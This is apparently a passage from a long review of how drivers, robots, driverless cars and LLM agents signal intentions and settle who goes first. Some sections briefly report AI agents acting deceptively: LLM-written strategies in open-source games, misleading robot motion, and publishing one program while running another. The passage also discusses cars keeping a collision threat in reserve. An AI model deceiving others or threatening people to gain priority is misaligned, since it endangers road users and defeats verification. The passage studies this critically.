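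Li and colleagues use three terms for the information in such an exchange. Prejudice is the distance between Ann's first belief about Bob and the truth, and Bob's behaviour helps to correct that belief. Pride is how much Ann's driving reveals about her determination to change lanes. Inquiry is how much Ann can expect, before she makes a move, to learn from Bob's reaction to it. If she holds a steady speed, and accommodating and stubborn drivers would respond alike, she will learn nothing. If she edges over, and accommodating drivers slow down nine times in ten but stubborn ones only once in ten, she can expect to gain 0.53 bits. Edging over can therefore be worthwhile even if it gets her no closer to the next lane.

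In the full model, the driver changing lanes picks a path by weighing pride and inquiry alongside self-interest and consideration for others. This driver also assumes that the other driver is watching and will respond. Li and colleagues fitted the weights separately to each of 40 lane changes in recordings of American traffic. The driver had to change lanes in 24 of these and chose to in the other 16.

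For compulsory lane changes, adding communication reduced the average error in predicted position by 15%, from 1.72 m to 1.46 m, on scenes not used to fit the model. The "up to 20%" in the paper's summary comes from the scenes that were used to fit it. For voluntary lane changes, the error fell only from 1.15 m to 1.07 m. Even the test behind the 15% was not very hard, because each lane change lasted about 15 seconds and supplied 50 three-second scenes, so the scenes overlap and the model had already seen the same driver.

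The fitted weight on pride was negative on average, which suggests that drivers tend to avoid making their intentions plain, especially when they don't have to change lanes. A driverless car that waits for a clear signal from every human driver could therefore be delayed for a long time. The weight on inquiry averaged close to zero but varied more, so some drivers seem to probe the intentions of those around them while others don't.

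Li and colleagues also asked ten drivers in linked simulators how clearly they had expressed themselves and understood each other. The answers agreed only loosely with the model, and neither main correlation was statistically significant (*p* = 0.07 and 0.08). All the drivers were human, so the results can't show how people read a driverless car's intentions. Most studies in which people share the road with automated cars use cars that follow a script. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, point out that such cars at best signal an intention and don't react to what the human does next.

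### External displays

Slowing down is an ambiguous signal. A car may slow to yield, as a precaution, or because its software is uncertain. A human driver can clear this up with a wave, and many engineers want driverless cars to do the same with an external display.

Tran and colleagues reviewed 620 publications from 2014 to 2025 on such displays. The most common designs use lights (163 publications), usually strips around the body of the car, or screens with words and symbols (153). Others give the car animated eyes or a face (47), make sounds (44), or project symbols such as a zebra crossing onto the road (37). The display may show that the car intends to yield, that it has noticed someone, or just that it is driving itself.

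*eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one display can serve different road users. Forty people in virtual-reality headsets took turns walking, cycling and driving. They met a driverless car that always gave way to them, sometimes with a blinking cyan light strip to signal that it was yielding and sometimes without. The researchers also varied how much else was happening in the street.

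| Average result | No display | Light strip |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety (−3 to +3) | 0.64 | 1.62 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 3.72 |
| Mental demand (1 to 20) | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| Drivers' time before entering the junction | 15.1 s | 13.8 s |
| Cyclists' time before entering the junction | 18.8 s | 20.2 s |

Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians all felt safer with the display, but their behaviour changed much less consistently. Drivers had the most to gain because they were at a three-car crossing where German priority rules required each driver to wait for another, a deadlock like the one with four cars under the right-hand rule. The blinking display in effect signalled that the car would go last, and the drivers went about a second sooner. The cyclists, who had priority anyway, took longer to go. They may have been watching for the light, since they looked at the car more when it had one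 in two of the three street conditions. The display had no significant effect on when pedestrians stepped into the road.

The study can't show whether people trusted the light too much, because the car always yielded, so trusting it was always right. It also can't show whether the light is self-explanatory. Colley and colleagues write that they didn't explain it, but the instructions in their appendix told participants that it would blink as soon as the car intended to let them cross. Some participants complained that the light came on too late. A light that blinks only once the car has stopped adds little to what people can already see, and the researchers suggest starting it 3 to 5 seconds before the car arrives.

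After a decade of research on car displays for pedestrians, Tran and colleagues ask whether the field is converging, diverging or stalling. They found 55 earlier reviews and taxonomies, none of which had tried to answer that question. Researchers broadly agree that a display should be simple and should show what the car intends to do, not tell pedestrians what to do. They still disagree about whether cars need displays at all. Critics say that pedestrians already decide from a car's movement, and that a display competes for their attention and may encourage them to rely on it too much. Supporters reply that people want displays, and that a light can replace eye contact and correct pedestrians' mistakes about what a car's movement means.

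Virtual-reality studies tend to give clear, favourable results, while trials with physical prototypes give more mixed ones. The results from Colley and colleagues are probably stronger evidence about comfort than about safety.

Companies have been cautious about putting external displays on passenger cars. Tran and colleagues found 29 concepts but only 10 deployments, some with hardly any display. In China, Baidu and Pony.ai rely mainly on the car's movement to communicate. Waymo introduced a roof dome in 2020 that helped riders find their car. By 2023 the dome also showed symbols about crossing pedestrians and warned cyclists that a door was about to open. American and Canadian rules restrict the colour, position and flashing of lamps, and a United Nations regulation allows only white symbols in projections. Tran and colleagues recommend putting less effort into new prototypes and more into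 settling what the existing evidence shows.

### When many vehicles signal at once

Most experiments involve one car and one person. On a busy street, a blinking "I am yielding" light doesn't show whom the car is yielding to. A pedestrian in front of the car and a cyclist beside it may both go, or each may assume the signal was for the other. Only 43 of the publications in Tran and colleagues' review looked at situations with several people or vehicles, and only 13 looked at how a display can address a particular person.

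A car can avoid this problem by showing only what it is going to do. "I am stopping" is true for everyone who sees it, but "you may cross" could be true for one person and dangerous for another. With 5 cars and 8 pedestrians there are 40 possible pairs, but 5 such broadcasts are enough, one from each car. A broadcast still gives no information about the rest of the traffic. In the virtual street that Colley and colleagues built, the driverless car stopped in the near lane while human drivers in the far lane kept going, so anyone who took the car's light to mean that the road was clear would have walked into moving traffic.

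Broadcasts don't help when the message is for one person. Hoggenmueller, Tomitsch and Worrall (2024), in *Designing Interactions with Shared AVs in Complex Urban Mobility Scenarios*, used a single light strip on a small driverless pod both to show the public what it was doing and to help a waiting rider recognise it. Fourteen people watched 360-degree recordings of several pods using the same campus avenue. They picked out the messages that were critical to them and filtered out the rest. Pulling over next to a rider also makes it fairly clear whom the pod is addressing. The way a pod pulled over and how close it came to the rider affected participants' trust, although they wanted more explicit ways to interact as well.

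### Programs that read each other

Software agents can publish what they intend to do, in place of physical cues such as a car's brake lights or lane position. A program might mark a file as taken so that other programs leave it alone. It could also let them read its code so that they know in advance how it will respond to them.

Moshe Tennenholtz worked out what this makes possible in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Take the prisoner's dilemma, and say that each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. A player who betrays a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets nothing. Instead of choosing a move, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program and then moves for its owner. The simplest one that achieves cooperation is:

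*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, betray.*

If both players submit this program, both get 3. A player who submits anything else will be betrayed and can get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Such a pair of programs is called a program equilibrium. Aumann's mediator couldn't achieve this outcome, since players were free to ignore its advice. With submitted programs, a player can't read the other's commitment first and then change its own. Tennenholtz showed that the same method can support a wide range of outcomes, roughly all those that give each player at least what it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent.

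Readable code would also help at the unmarked crossing. A driver there has to judge how likely the other is to wait, but a car that can read the other's program can be certain before either moves. In the legibility formula, the true intention then has a probability of 1 from the start. Two identical programs would still need something to tell them apart, such as which car is on the right, or both would make the same move.

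The simplest program is brittle, though, because it defects if the other program's text differs at all, even by an extra space or a renamed variable. Two companies' programs that behave in exactly the same way would defect against each other if they were written differently. It would be better to check what the other program does, but if each program does this by running the other, neither ever finishes.

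Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) offers a solution. With a small probability, say 5%, the program cooperates without checking. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. Two such programs always stop eventually, after about 20 nested simulations on average, and they cooperate. A program that always betrays this one gets cooperation 5% of the time and averages 1.2 points, much less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. In *Similarity-based Cooperative Equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld and colleagues give each agent a single number measuring how similar the other is, instead of the other's code. They prove that this can be enough for cooperation, which makes near-copies less of a problem.

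Language models can already write programs for games in which each side can read the other's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner tested how well leading models could predict what other programs would do, and had the models write their own for repeated games. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative and others were deceptive. Readable code therefore isn't enough to make agents cooperate, though it gives an opponent or an auditor a chance to detect deception.

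These were short programs, but the models that wrote them are much harder to read. A large language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and nobody can yet tell from them how it will act in every situation. Running a copy of the model to see what it does takes time and money, and a second run may give a different answer. Reading an agent's written plan takes less time and money, but the agent can depart from the plan.

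An agent can also use its motion to mislead observers about its goal. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the legibility formalism to this kind of deception. If the robot in the lobby wants the left-hand door but starts with the same swerve to the right, the observer will be 73% sure of the wrong door after 2.5 m. The deception adds 1.5 m to the robot's path. Honest agents face a different risk, since others can take advantage of a car that they know will always yield.

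The simplest deception with software is to publish one program and run another. Tennenholtz's players can't do this, because the game runs the programs they submit. Outside the game, agents need another way to verify which code is running, perhaps a trusted operator or secure hardware that certifies it. This would bring back a central authority, though one that only checks the agents' code and leaves them to settle priority themselves.

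## Who goes first when no rule decides

An agent can know what everyone around it intends and still have no way to decide who should go first. People usually settle this with small advances and retreats. That is harder for robots, partly because their designers make them very cautious.

### The freezing robot problem

In 2010 the roboticists Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described what they called the freezing robot problem. A robot crossing a crowded room predicts where each person will walk, looks for a path that avoids them all, and finds none. It then stops or makes a wide and sometimes dangerous detour, while people pass through the same crowd without difficulty.

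Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that even perfect predictions of each person's movements wouldn't be enough for a robot to move well through a crowd. Many researchers had tried to make these predictions more precise because uncertainty about where people will go can leave a robot no clear path. People walk at about 1.4 m a second, so if the robot doesn't know which way someone will turn, three seconds later they could be anywhere within 4.2 m of where they started. A few circles of that size fill a room. But suppose five people are walking towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, and it knows exactly where each would go if it weren't there. Their paths leave no gap, so the robot goes around them, although they would have moved apart to let it through. In one cafeteria run, a robot that planned like this hit a wall while trying to make way.

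Trautman's solution was to predict the people and the robot together. His planner treats any future in which two of them come too close as unlikely, so in the likely futures everyone bends their path a little. The robot then follows its own path from one of those futures. He and his colleagues did 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at busy times. With nearly one person per square metre, the best version did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

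The method relies on people doing their share to avoid collisions, and they have less reason to if they know that the robot will always stop. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, call it the "freezing robot problem" when people learn that they can push in front of a robot and it makes little or no progress. Better prediction doesn't help, because the robot may be right to expect that nobody will make way for it.

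### Pedestrians and cars that always yield

In 2016 Adam Millard-Ball, a professor of environmental studies, considered how such behaviour could affect a city in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*. The paper explains that pedestrians today usually yield to cars even when they have the right of way, because they would come off worse in a collision and the driver may be drunk or distracted. A driverless car can't be drunk or distracted. In the earlier example of a driver meeting a pedestrian, the pedestrian had to be 99.9% sure that the driver would wait. A car that always stops gives pedestrians that assurance, as long as it has room to brake.

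Pedestrians would then cross wherever they liked, and cyclists would ride in the middle of the lane. Driverless cars would become slow in dense city centres, and some people would walk or cycle instead. Millard-Ball suggested that the cars might also cut in front of each other, since the car behind was sure to brake. A city could respond with fences and fines for jaywalking, or it could give the streets over to pedestrians. He saw the second option as an opportunity, and many of the people who waited at the edge of Elwick Square would probably agree. But buses and ambulances can also get stuck behind a frozen car.

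The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* reports the qualification in Millard-Ball's paper that people can exploit driverless cars only if they can recognise them. As long as most cars have human drivers, a pedestrian who can't tell which cars are driverless has good reason to wait. Today's robotaxis are easy to spot, so this offers them little protection.

There is some field evidence that pedestrians exploit driverless vehicles. *Empowering Autonomous Shuttles with Next-Generation Infrastructure* (2024) describes a driverless shuttle at a trade fair, where pedestrians crossed against a red light in 65 of 208 crossings. Most were deliberately testing the shuttle, and some delays exceeded 40 seconds. Trade fair visitors are unusually curious about new machines, so the rate would probably be lower on an ordinary street, at least until crossing in front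 of the shuttle became a habit.

Other drivers can take advantage too. Robotaxi passengers interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) said the cars were overcautious and that other vehicles cut them off. One passenger said that drivers in Wuhan won't necessarily yield to you.

### Waymo's cars stop being so polite

In an NPR interview that KRWG (2025) carried, Katherine Bindley of the Wall Street Journal said that Waymo's cars used to always let the human driver go first when the two tied at a four-way stop. The written rule gives priority to the car on the right, but she said that in practice the more assertive driver tends to go first.

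In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior product manager at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He called this necessary for expanding in San Francisco and said that cars become disruptive when they are too passive. At one four-way stop, a Waymo set off alongside the car in the next lane instead of waiting its turn. Another Waymo startled a man on a pedestrian crossing by starting to accelerate as soon as he had cleared the front of it. Police also stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn, which broke an explicit rule but had no bearing on who goes first.

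Ludwick's explanation fits Millard-Ball's prediction that yielding cars would be slow, but it isn't evidence that people had been exploiting the cars. Cars can disrupt traffic by hesitating, even if nobody tries to take advantage of them.

SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reports that another Waymo manager, David Margines, considers assertive driving more predictable and says it has made the cars safer. That is plausible, because drivers behind an overcautious car can't tell when it will go. But the evidence is hard to assess from outside. Bindley gives Waymo's figure of 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but this covers 100 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas and doesn't separate the years of polite driving from the years of assertive driving. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation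 that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. A crash statistic would not include these or show how many people now hesitate to cross.

### Sequential Chicken

Millard-Ball thought that driverless cars were certain to lose the game of chicken, because the surest way to win is to prefer a crash to backing down. In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) proposed a compromise called Sequential Chicken, in which the car usually yields but is never certain to.

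The model divides the paths of a car and a pedestrian into squares, numbered by their distance from the point where the paths cross. On each turn, both simultaneously choose to move one square (slow) or two (fast). They collide if both are on square 0 or 1 at once. They can't steer or stop, and they can signal only through their speed. All outcomes are measured in seconds, so a collision is equivalent to some number of seconds of delay.

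If the car is *y* squares away and the pedestrian *x*, the value of their position depends on the four positions that could come next:

*v*(*y*, *x*) = value of the game

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Car slow** | *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 1) | *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 2) |
| **Car fast** | *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 1) | *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 2) |

The "value" is what each player can expect in the equilibrium that treats both alike, as in the two-driver crossing. The solution starts next to the collision point, where the outcomes are known, and works backwards.

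Suppose both players are 3 squares away. A turn lasts one second, and a slow move loses half a second compared with a fast one. A collision counts as a loss of 3 seconds, which is far too low for a real collision but best fits the experiment described below. If both go fast, they reach square 1 together and collide. If both go slow, they reach square 2, where every combination of moves leads to a collision on the next turn. If only one slows down, the other gets through first.

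| Cost to this player, in seconds | Other goes slow | Other goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **This player goes slow** | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| **This player goes fast** | 0 | 3 |

Let *q* be the probability that the other player slows down. The two choices are equally good when

3(1 − *q*) = 3.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*), so *q* = 2.5/6, or about 0.42.

Each player then expects to lose 1.75 seconds. Entering that number in the tables for positions farther back and repeating the calculation gives the following chances of yielding at the squares the players would pass through if both kept going fast.

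| Distance of both players from the collision point | Chance that each yields on this turn |
|---|---|
| 11 squares | 10% |
| 9 squares | 17% |
| 7 squares | 26% |
| 5 squares | 37% |
| 3 squares | 42% |

The contest ends when one player slows down and the other doesn't, and the faster player goes first. Until then, both players become more likely to yield as they get closer. The chance of yielding never reaches 100%, so a pedestrian who always pushes in front of a car that behaves this way takes a small risk each time.

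In this example, players who start 11 squares away collide in about 9% of meetings. If a collision is as bad as a 100-second delay, each player yields about half the time at 11 squares and the collision rate falls to about 1%. People who care more about avoiding a collision should therefore yield earlier, so an observer can estimate how much they care from when they slow down.

### Twenty-seven pedestrians and a very slow car

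Soni and Fox tested the model with OpenPodcar2, a small driverless vehicle that carries one passenger. They recruited 27 people and asked each to cross its path 20 times. The car detected the approaching pedestrian and predicted when their paths would meet. Every half second, it set its speed from the model's solution, which assumed that a collision was as bad as a 100-second delay.

The car couldn't go faster than 0.2 m a second, about a seventh of walking pace. To slow the pedestrians by a similar ratio, the researchers made them take small steps and put one foot on every floor tile. A passenger held a switch that stopped the car when released. The pedestrians knew this, and under the instructions a pedestrian counted as "dead" and the crossing as failed if the passenger had to intervene.

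Of 5,773 recorded moments, 572 were contested, meaning that the pedestrian and the car would have met if both had kept going. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of these and the car in 43%. That split is weak evidence of who would win on a street, because the researchers moved the car's starting point closer after a pedestrian won and farther back after one lost. This produced plenty of close contests but also pushed the results towards an even split.

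The timing of the pedestrians' decisions is more informative. Hardly any pedestrians had yielded by the time they were 4 m from the collision point, but nearly all had by the time they reached it, unless the car had yielded first. The model reproduced this pattern well, with a best-fitting collision cost of only 3 seconds. It fitted poorly in the last metre, where it predicted that pedestrians would yield about half the time, but they nearly always did.

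People would normally consider being hit by a car much worse than losing 3 seconds, and the safety limits probably explain most of that figure. A collision at 0.2 m per second would hardly hurt, and the passenger was there to prevent one. The passenger had to make an emergency stop in three crossings. The pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had deliberately tested the passenger's reactions and would have been less aggressive without the safety switch. Soni and Fox suggest that the 3 seconds may also include discomfort at the vehicle coming too close, since the model counts a near miss within the same square as a collision.

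The experiment shows that people's yielding roughly follows the curve the model predicts. It doesn't show that a car gets through traffic faster by using this strategy, because it included no comparison runs with a car that always yielded.

### Should a car keep a threat in reserve?

Soni and Fox expect that people would consider a real collision as bad as losing something like millions of seconds. If the figure is one million seconds, or about twelve days, the chance of a collision can't exceed about one in a million per contested meeting, because in the version of the game solved above, players who start far enough apart expect to lose no more than about a second in total. At that rate, a fleet of 3,000 cars, each with 100 contested meetings a day, could have up to one collision every three days or so.

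Human drivers also endanger pedestrians who push in, because they sometimes fail to look or brake in time, and we punish some of those failures. A company that programmed its cars to keep going occasionally when they could have stopped, however, would be choosing in advance to hit a few people so that the rest would give way. A penalty of twelve days is also very low for a collision that might kill someone. A higher penalty would lower the collision rate, but any car that follows the model exactly must still sometimes keep going when it could stop, even if it hits someone.

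The best reply is that the threat could be coming uncomfortably close instead of colliding. Soni and Fox point to work suggesting that this could be enough, since people dislike having their personal space invaded. Such a threat is far easier to defend than a collision, though it works badly for blind people, who may not notice the warning, and for anyone who can't move away quickly. It also tends to favour the stronger party. In an extension of the model that Soni and Fox describe, a car facing a weaker pedestrian becomes less likely to yield and wins more often.

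Leaving priority to drivers' discretion can also be unfair to some pedestrians, whereas a zebra crossing gives them all the same right of way. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) cites research showing that Black pedestrians wait about 30% longer than white pedestrians for drivers to yield, and warns that cars driven by large language models can pick up such biases.

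A self-driving car can save some time without threatening anybody. It can take its turn promptly at a stop sign and move off as soon as a pedestrian is clear, as Waymo's cars now seem to do, while still braking for anyone who steps out. A determined pedestrian can still make it stop, but most people won't want to test whether a car will brake for them, particularly while human drivers are still on the road.

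### When the other car runs the same program

People at a crossing differ in how hurried or bold they are, and those differences help settle who goes first. Two cars running the same software may not differ in this way. If they see mirror images of the same scene and always respond to a scene in the same way, both will go or both will wait. With cautious software, both usually wait, and they can keep waiting indefinitely.

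A wait-for graph makes this kind of standstill easy to detect. It has a point for every agent and an arrow from one agent to another if the first is waiting for the second to move. If the arrows form a loop, the agents on it are deadlocked.

When four cars arrive together and each must yield to the car on its right, the graph is a loop. With each car named after the side it comes from, it looks like this:

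South → East → North → West → South

With only three cars there is no loop. If nobody comes from the west, the northern car has nothing on its right and can go, followed by the eastern car and then the southern one. With four cars, only one has to go out of turn, and the rule then sets the order for the other three.

One way to choose that car is by chance. Suppose that in every round each car tries to go with probability 1/4. The probability that exactly one tries is

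4 × 1/4 × (3/4)³ = 27/64, or about 42%.

When four cars wait at a junction and each tries to go with probability 1/4, exactly one tries in 42% of rounds. No car tries in 32% of rounds, and two or more try in the other 26%, so they have to notice each other and stop. On average, it takes 64/27, or about 2.4, rounds to get a car through. For four cars, 1/4 is the best probability to use. If each tried half the time, exactly one would go in only 25% of rounds. Random choice therefore works best when the cars know how many of them are waiting. A failed attempt must also be harmless, so cars at a junction have to creep forward slowly enough to stop.

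A fixed order avoids the wasted rounds. Each car gets a different number and waits only for cars with lower numbers. Every arrow in the wait-for graph then points from a higher number to a lower one, so the arrows can't form a loop and the cars can't deadlock. But all the cars need to know the numbers and trust them, and a car with a high number will keep losing ties unless the numbers change from time to time.

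Arrival time is the fairest number to use, and four-way stops already rely on it. It fails in close cases, because two cars may measure the times slightly differently. They deadlock again if each calculates that the other arrived first, and they both enter the intersection if each calculates that it arrived first itself.

### Looking for deadlocks in simulation

*STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches for traffic situations in which driverless cars get stuck waiting for each other. It sets up a simulated junction with a handful of cars that all run the same software, then adjusts their routes and starting times so that they reach the same spot at the same moment. The researchers can't see why a car has stopped, so the tool infers the arrows of the wait-for graph, drawing one when a car has stood still for 5 seconds and another car's predicted path conflicts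 with its own.

The researchers tested two driving systems built for research, Roach and OpenCDA, at a crossroads, a T-junction, a roundabout and a motorway merge. Roach is a neural network that turns information about the surroundings into driving commands. OpenCDA uses separate modules and lets cars communicate and cooperate. For comparison, the researchers also ran DoppelTest, an older tool that looks for safety problems among several driverless cars. People then reviewed recordings of the suspected deadlocks. The table gives averages over five runs.

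| Simulated deadlocks | STCLocker, flagged | STCLocker, confirmed | DoppelTest, flagged | DoppelTest, confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Roach** | 65.4 | 46.4 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| **OpenCDA (cars communicate)** | 122.8 | 48.2 | 52.6 | 29.2 |
| **Both** | 188.2 | 94.6 | 58.8 | 34.2 |

STCLocker found about three times as many deadlocks as DoppelTest, whichever way we count, but the reviewers confirmed only half of the cases STCLocker flagged.

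Cheng and colleagues note that OpenCDA produced nearly twice as many deadlocks as Roach, even though its cars can communicate, and suggest that its cooperation rules are too sensitive to the order in which the cars make decisions. But the difference almost disappears in the confirmed cases, 48.2 against 46.4. The results show that communication wasn't enough to prevent deadlock, but not that it made deadlock more common.

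Cooperation can cause a standstill. In one OpenCDA case, a car slowed down to join a line of vehicles behind another car, which slowed down to avoid it. Each kept slowing in response to the other until both had stopped. Sending the message "I am letting you in" doesn't help if the other car sends the same message back.

These numbers don't measure how often driverless cars deadlock on real roads, because the tool was searching for deadlocks and neither system is a commercial product. Still, even randomly generated traffic produced some confirmed deadlocks in both systems.

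Identical cars can also cause problems without getting stuck. In the summer of 2024, Waymos using a San Francisco car park kept honking at one another, sometimes at four in the morning. Waymo had programmed its cars to honk when another vehicle reversed too close to them, which is sensible on a street. In a car park full of Waymos backing into spaces, they repeatedly triggered each other's horns. The neighbours complained until the company changed the software.

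### Language models at the crossing

An agent that can reason about other agents might manage these encounters better than one with a fixed reaction. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (Kumar, 2026) tested six language models on written descriptions of traffic. At every turn, the model received the vehicles' positions and speeds and chose its next action. The other party had a hidden intention, such as driving through or giving way, which the model had to infer from that party's movement.

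The three situations involved a car at a T-junction that might yield, a pedestrian who might cross or only pretend to, and a car on a main road that might make room for a merging car. Each model played each situation 200 times.

| Success rate | T-junction | Pedestrian | Merge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3 30B** | 83% | 71% | 50% | 68% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 96% | 49% | 56% | 67% |
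| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 92% | 44% | 50% | 62% |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 98% | 17% | 52% | 56% |
| **Mistral Small 3.2** | 58% | 58% | 50% | 56% |
| **Llama 3.2 3B** | 41% | 62% | 39% | 47% |
| **Always go** | 49% | 61% | 64% | 58% |

Kumar reports 100% for a short set of simple, hand-written rules in all three situations, but 89% at the T-junction in a separate run. At the junction, for example, the car creeps forward, watches how the other car responds and goes only when that response is clear.

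DeepSeek was almost perfect at the T-junction but very poor with pedestrians. Most of its failures with pedestrians were timeouts rather than collisions. It ran out of time in 65% of those episodes, typically because it braked for a feint and then edged forward without ever getting past. This resembles the freezing robot problem, but here a single pedestrian was enough to cause it. At the T-junction, Mistral chose the right manoeuvre 92% of the time but completed it safely in only 58% of attempts. At the merge, every model did worse than a car that always went ahead, mainly because the models failed to slow down and merge behind a driver who wasn't going to make room.

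In the most difficult version of the T-junction, the other car bluffed by braking a little, as if to yield, then speeding up once the model moved. Qwen's success rate fell from 90% to 40% and DeepSeek's from 90% to 60%. Gemini stayed near 100%, apparently because it waited until the other car had committed to a move. This works against a bluffing car, but if both agents waited for each other to commit, neither would ever leave the junction.

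All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones are now available, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do. The other party in every episode also followed a script, with a definite intention for the model to discover. When two copies of a model meet, each may be waiting to find out what the other intends before either has decided.

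## Conventions and restraint in groups of AI agents

Two copies of a language model that meet once at a junction can rely only on what they observe there. Copies in a group whose members meet repeatedly can also learn from earlier encounters, as Lewis's telephone callers did. Researchers have tested whether such groups can develop their own ways of coordinating. Most of the tests use LLM agents, programs that act through tools and use a large language model to decide what to do.

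The experiments use two kinds of task. In one, the agents have to agree on one of several equally good options. In the other, each agent gains by taking more than its share, but the group does well only if everyone holds back. In Bicchieri's terms, the first kind needs a convention and the second a norm. LLM agents have been much more reliable at the first.

### The naming game

In the naming game, agents try to settle on one name for something without a vote or a leader. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a model play it. Each turn has four steps:

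1. The experiment's software pairs two agents at random.
2. Each agent picks a name from the same list of ten letters, without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If they don't, both lose 50.
4. Each agent adds the result to its memory, which holds its last five turns.

The prompt describes a game with one partner and doesn't mention a group, so an agent has no reason to consider what the rest of the population does.

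At the start, two agents that choose at random match one time in ten, and each loses 35 points a turn on average. Once everyone uses the same letter, each gains 100 points a turn. Memory is enough for the agents to reach this agreement. An agent that has just matched on K tends to play K again, which makes K a slightly better choice for the next agent it meets. A letter with a small lead therefore produces matches more often, and more agents adopt it.

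Ashery and colleagues tested three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With each model, groups came to agree on one letter, and with all but the oldest model they did so within about 15 population-wide rounds. Groups of 200 needed about as many rounds as groups of 24, although their members rarely met the same partner twice.

### Which name wins

Some letters won far more often than others, though each should win equally often if they are equally good. This was partly because individual agents had preferences from the first turn. When the list contained the whole alphabet, they strongly preferred A, so every group settled on it.

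A bias can also appear in the group when individual agents have none. With only Q and M to choose from, agents running Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time on their first turn, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By the third turn, they picked it 56% of the time. The increase came from how the agents responded to failure. Agents that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while agents that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Later partners then met M more often, which increased its lead.

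A follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), found that larger groups are more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reaches agreement chooses the same word. That size was two agents for a Llama model choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for a Qwen model choosing between "Black" and "White". The largest groups consisted of simple stand-ins that chose words with probabilities measured from the real models (Anagnou and Salge, *In Search of Machine Normativity*, 2026).

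Testing one agent can give the wrong answer about which convention a group will adopt. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more preferred "gay". Finding out what a group will adopt requires running the group, or at least simulating it.

Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a convention holds. They started groups in full agreement on one name and then introduced committed agents, which always used the other name. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% could overturn a convention. For LLM agents, the necessary share ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% (16 agents in a group of 24), depending on the model and on which name the group had started with. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents.

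A convention that every agent follows can be either very secure or very fragile, and watching the agents follow it doesn't reveal which. In the worst case, one faulty program could change how all the agents sharing a road or a computer system behave.

### When agents need to choose differently

Identical agents do well in the naming game because they all have to do the same thing. Similarity makes coordination harder when agents have to act differently, as when identical cars meet at a crossing and some must wait while others go.

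*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that had to divide their requests between resources to complete up to eight jobs. Some groups got no extra information. In others, the prompt included a number, either the same for all nine agents or different for each.

| Average jobs completed, out of eight | No number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
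|---|---|---|---|
| **Sol** | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| **Gemini** | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

The numbers helped because they gave identical agents something to differ on, as "the car on the right" does for two drivers. They carried no useful information about the jobs. Sol's agents sent almost the same number of requests to resource A whether their group had one number or nine (160 and 158 out of 216). The different numbers must have spread those requests more evenly across groups, so that fewer groups sent too many or too few. They didn't help a third model, Haiku, whose agents chose A every time.

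The same difficulty appears in the El Farol problem, named after a bar that people enjoy only when it isn't too full. Everyone has to guess how many others will go, and if they all make the same guess, they are all wrong. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that LLM agents competing for limited capacity coordinated no better than people or simple baseline programs. Earlier work on the problem found that a mixture of behaviours helps a group more than clever individuals do.

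### Ninety thousand agents on one website

Agents in these experiments have a score to improve, but those on Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents can post, had no assigned common task. In *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, Yee and Koh (2026) analysed an archive of 90,704 agents covering just over three weeks in January and February 2026.

Yee and Koh looked for joint work in 60,045 technical discussions. Only 164 had at least three agents, five comments and half an hour of activity. They scored each discussion from 0 to 1 on its comments and on whether it contained code, tests and valid syntax. Only 6.7% reached 0.5. Threads by a single agent, matched for length and topic area, scored 0.88 standard deviations higher, a large difference.

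Yee and Koh warn that the problems that draw in several agents may be harder to begin with. The score also favours code so heavily that a group that solved a problem in words could hardly pass. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that working together made the agents worse. The count of 164 is more informative, because it suggests that agents left to themselves seldom make a sustained attempt. About 93.5% of the agents barely interacted with others.

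### Five agents and a lake

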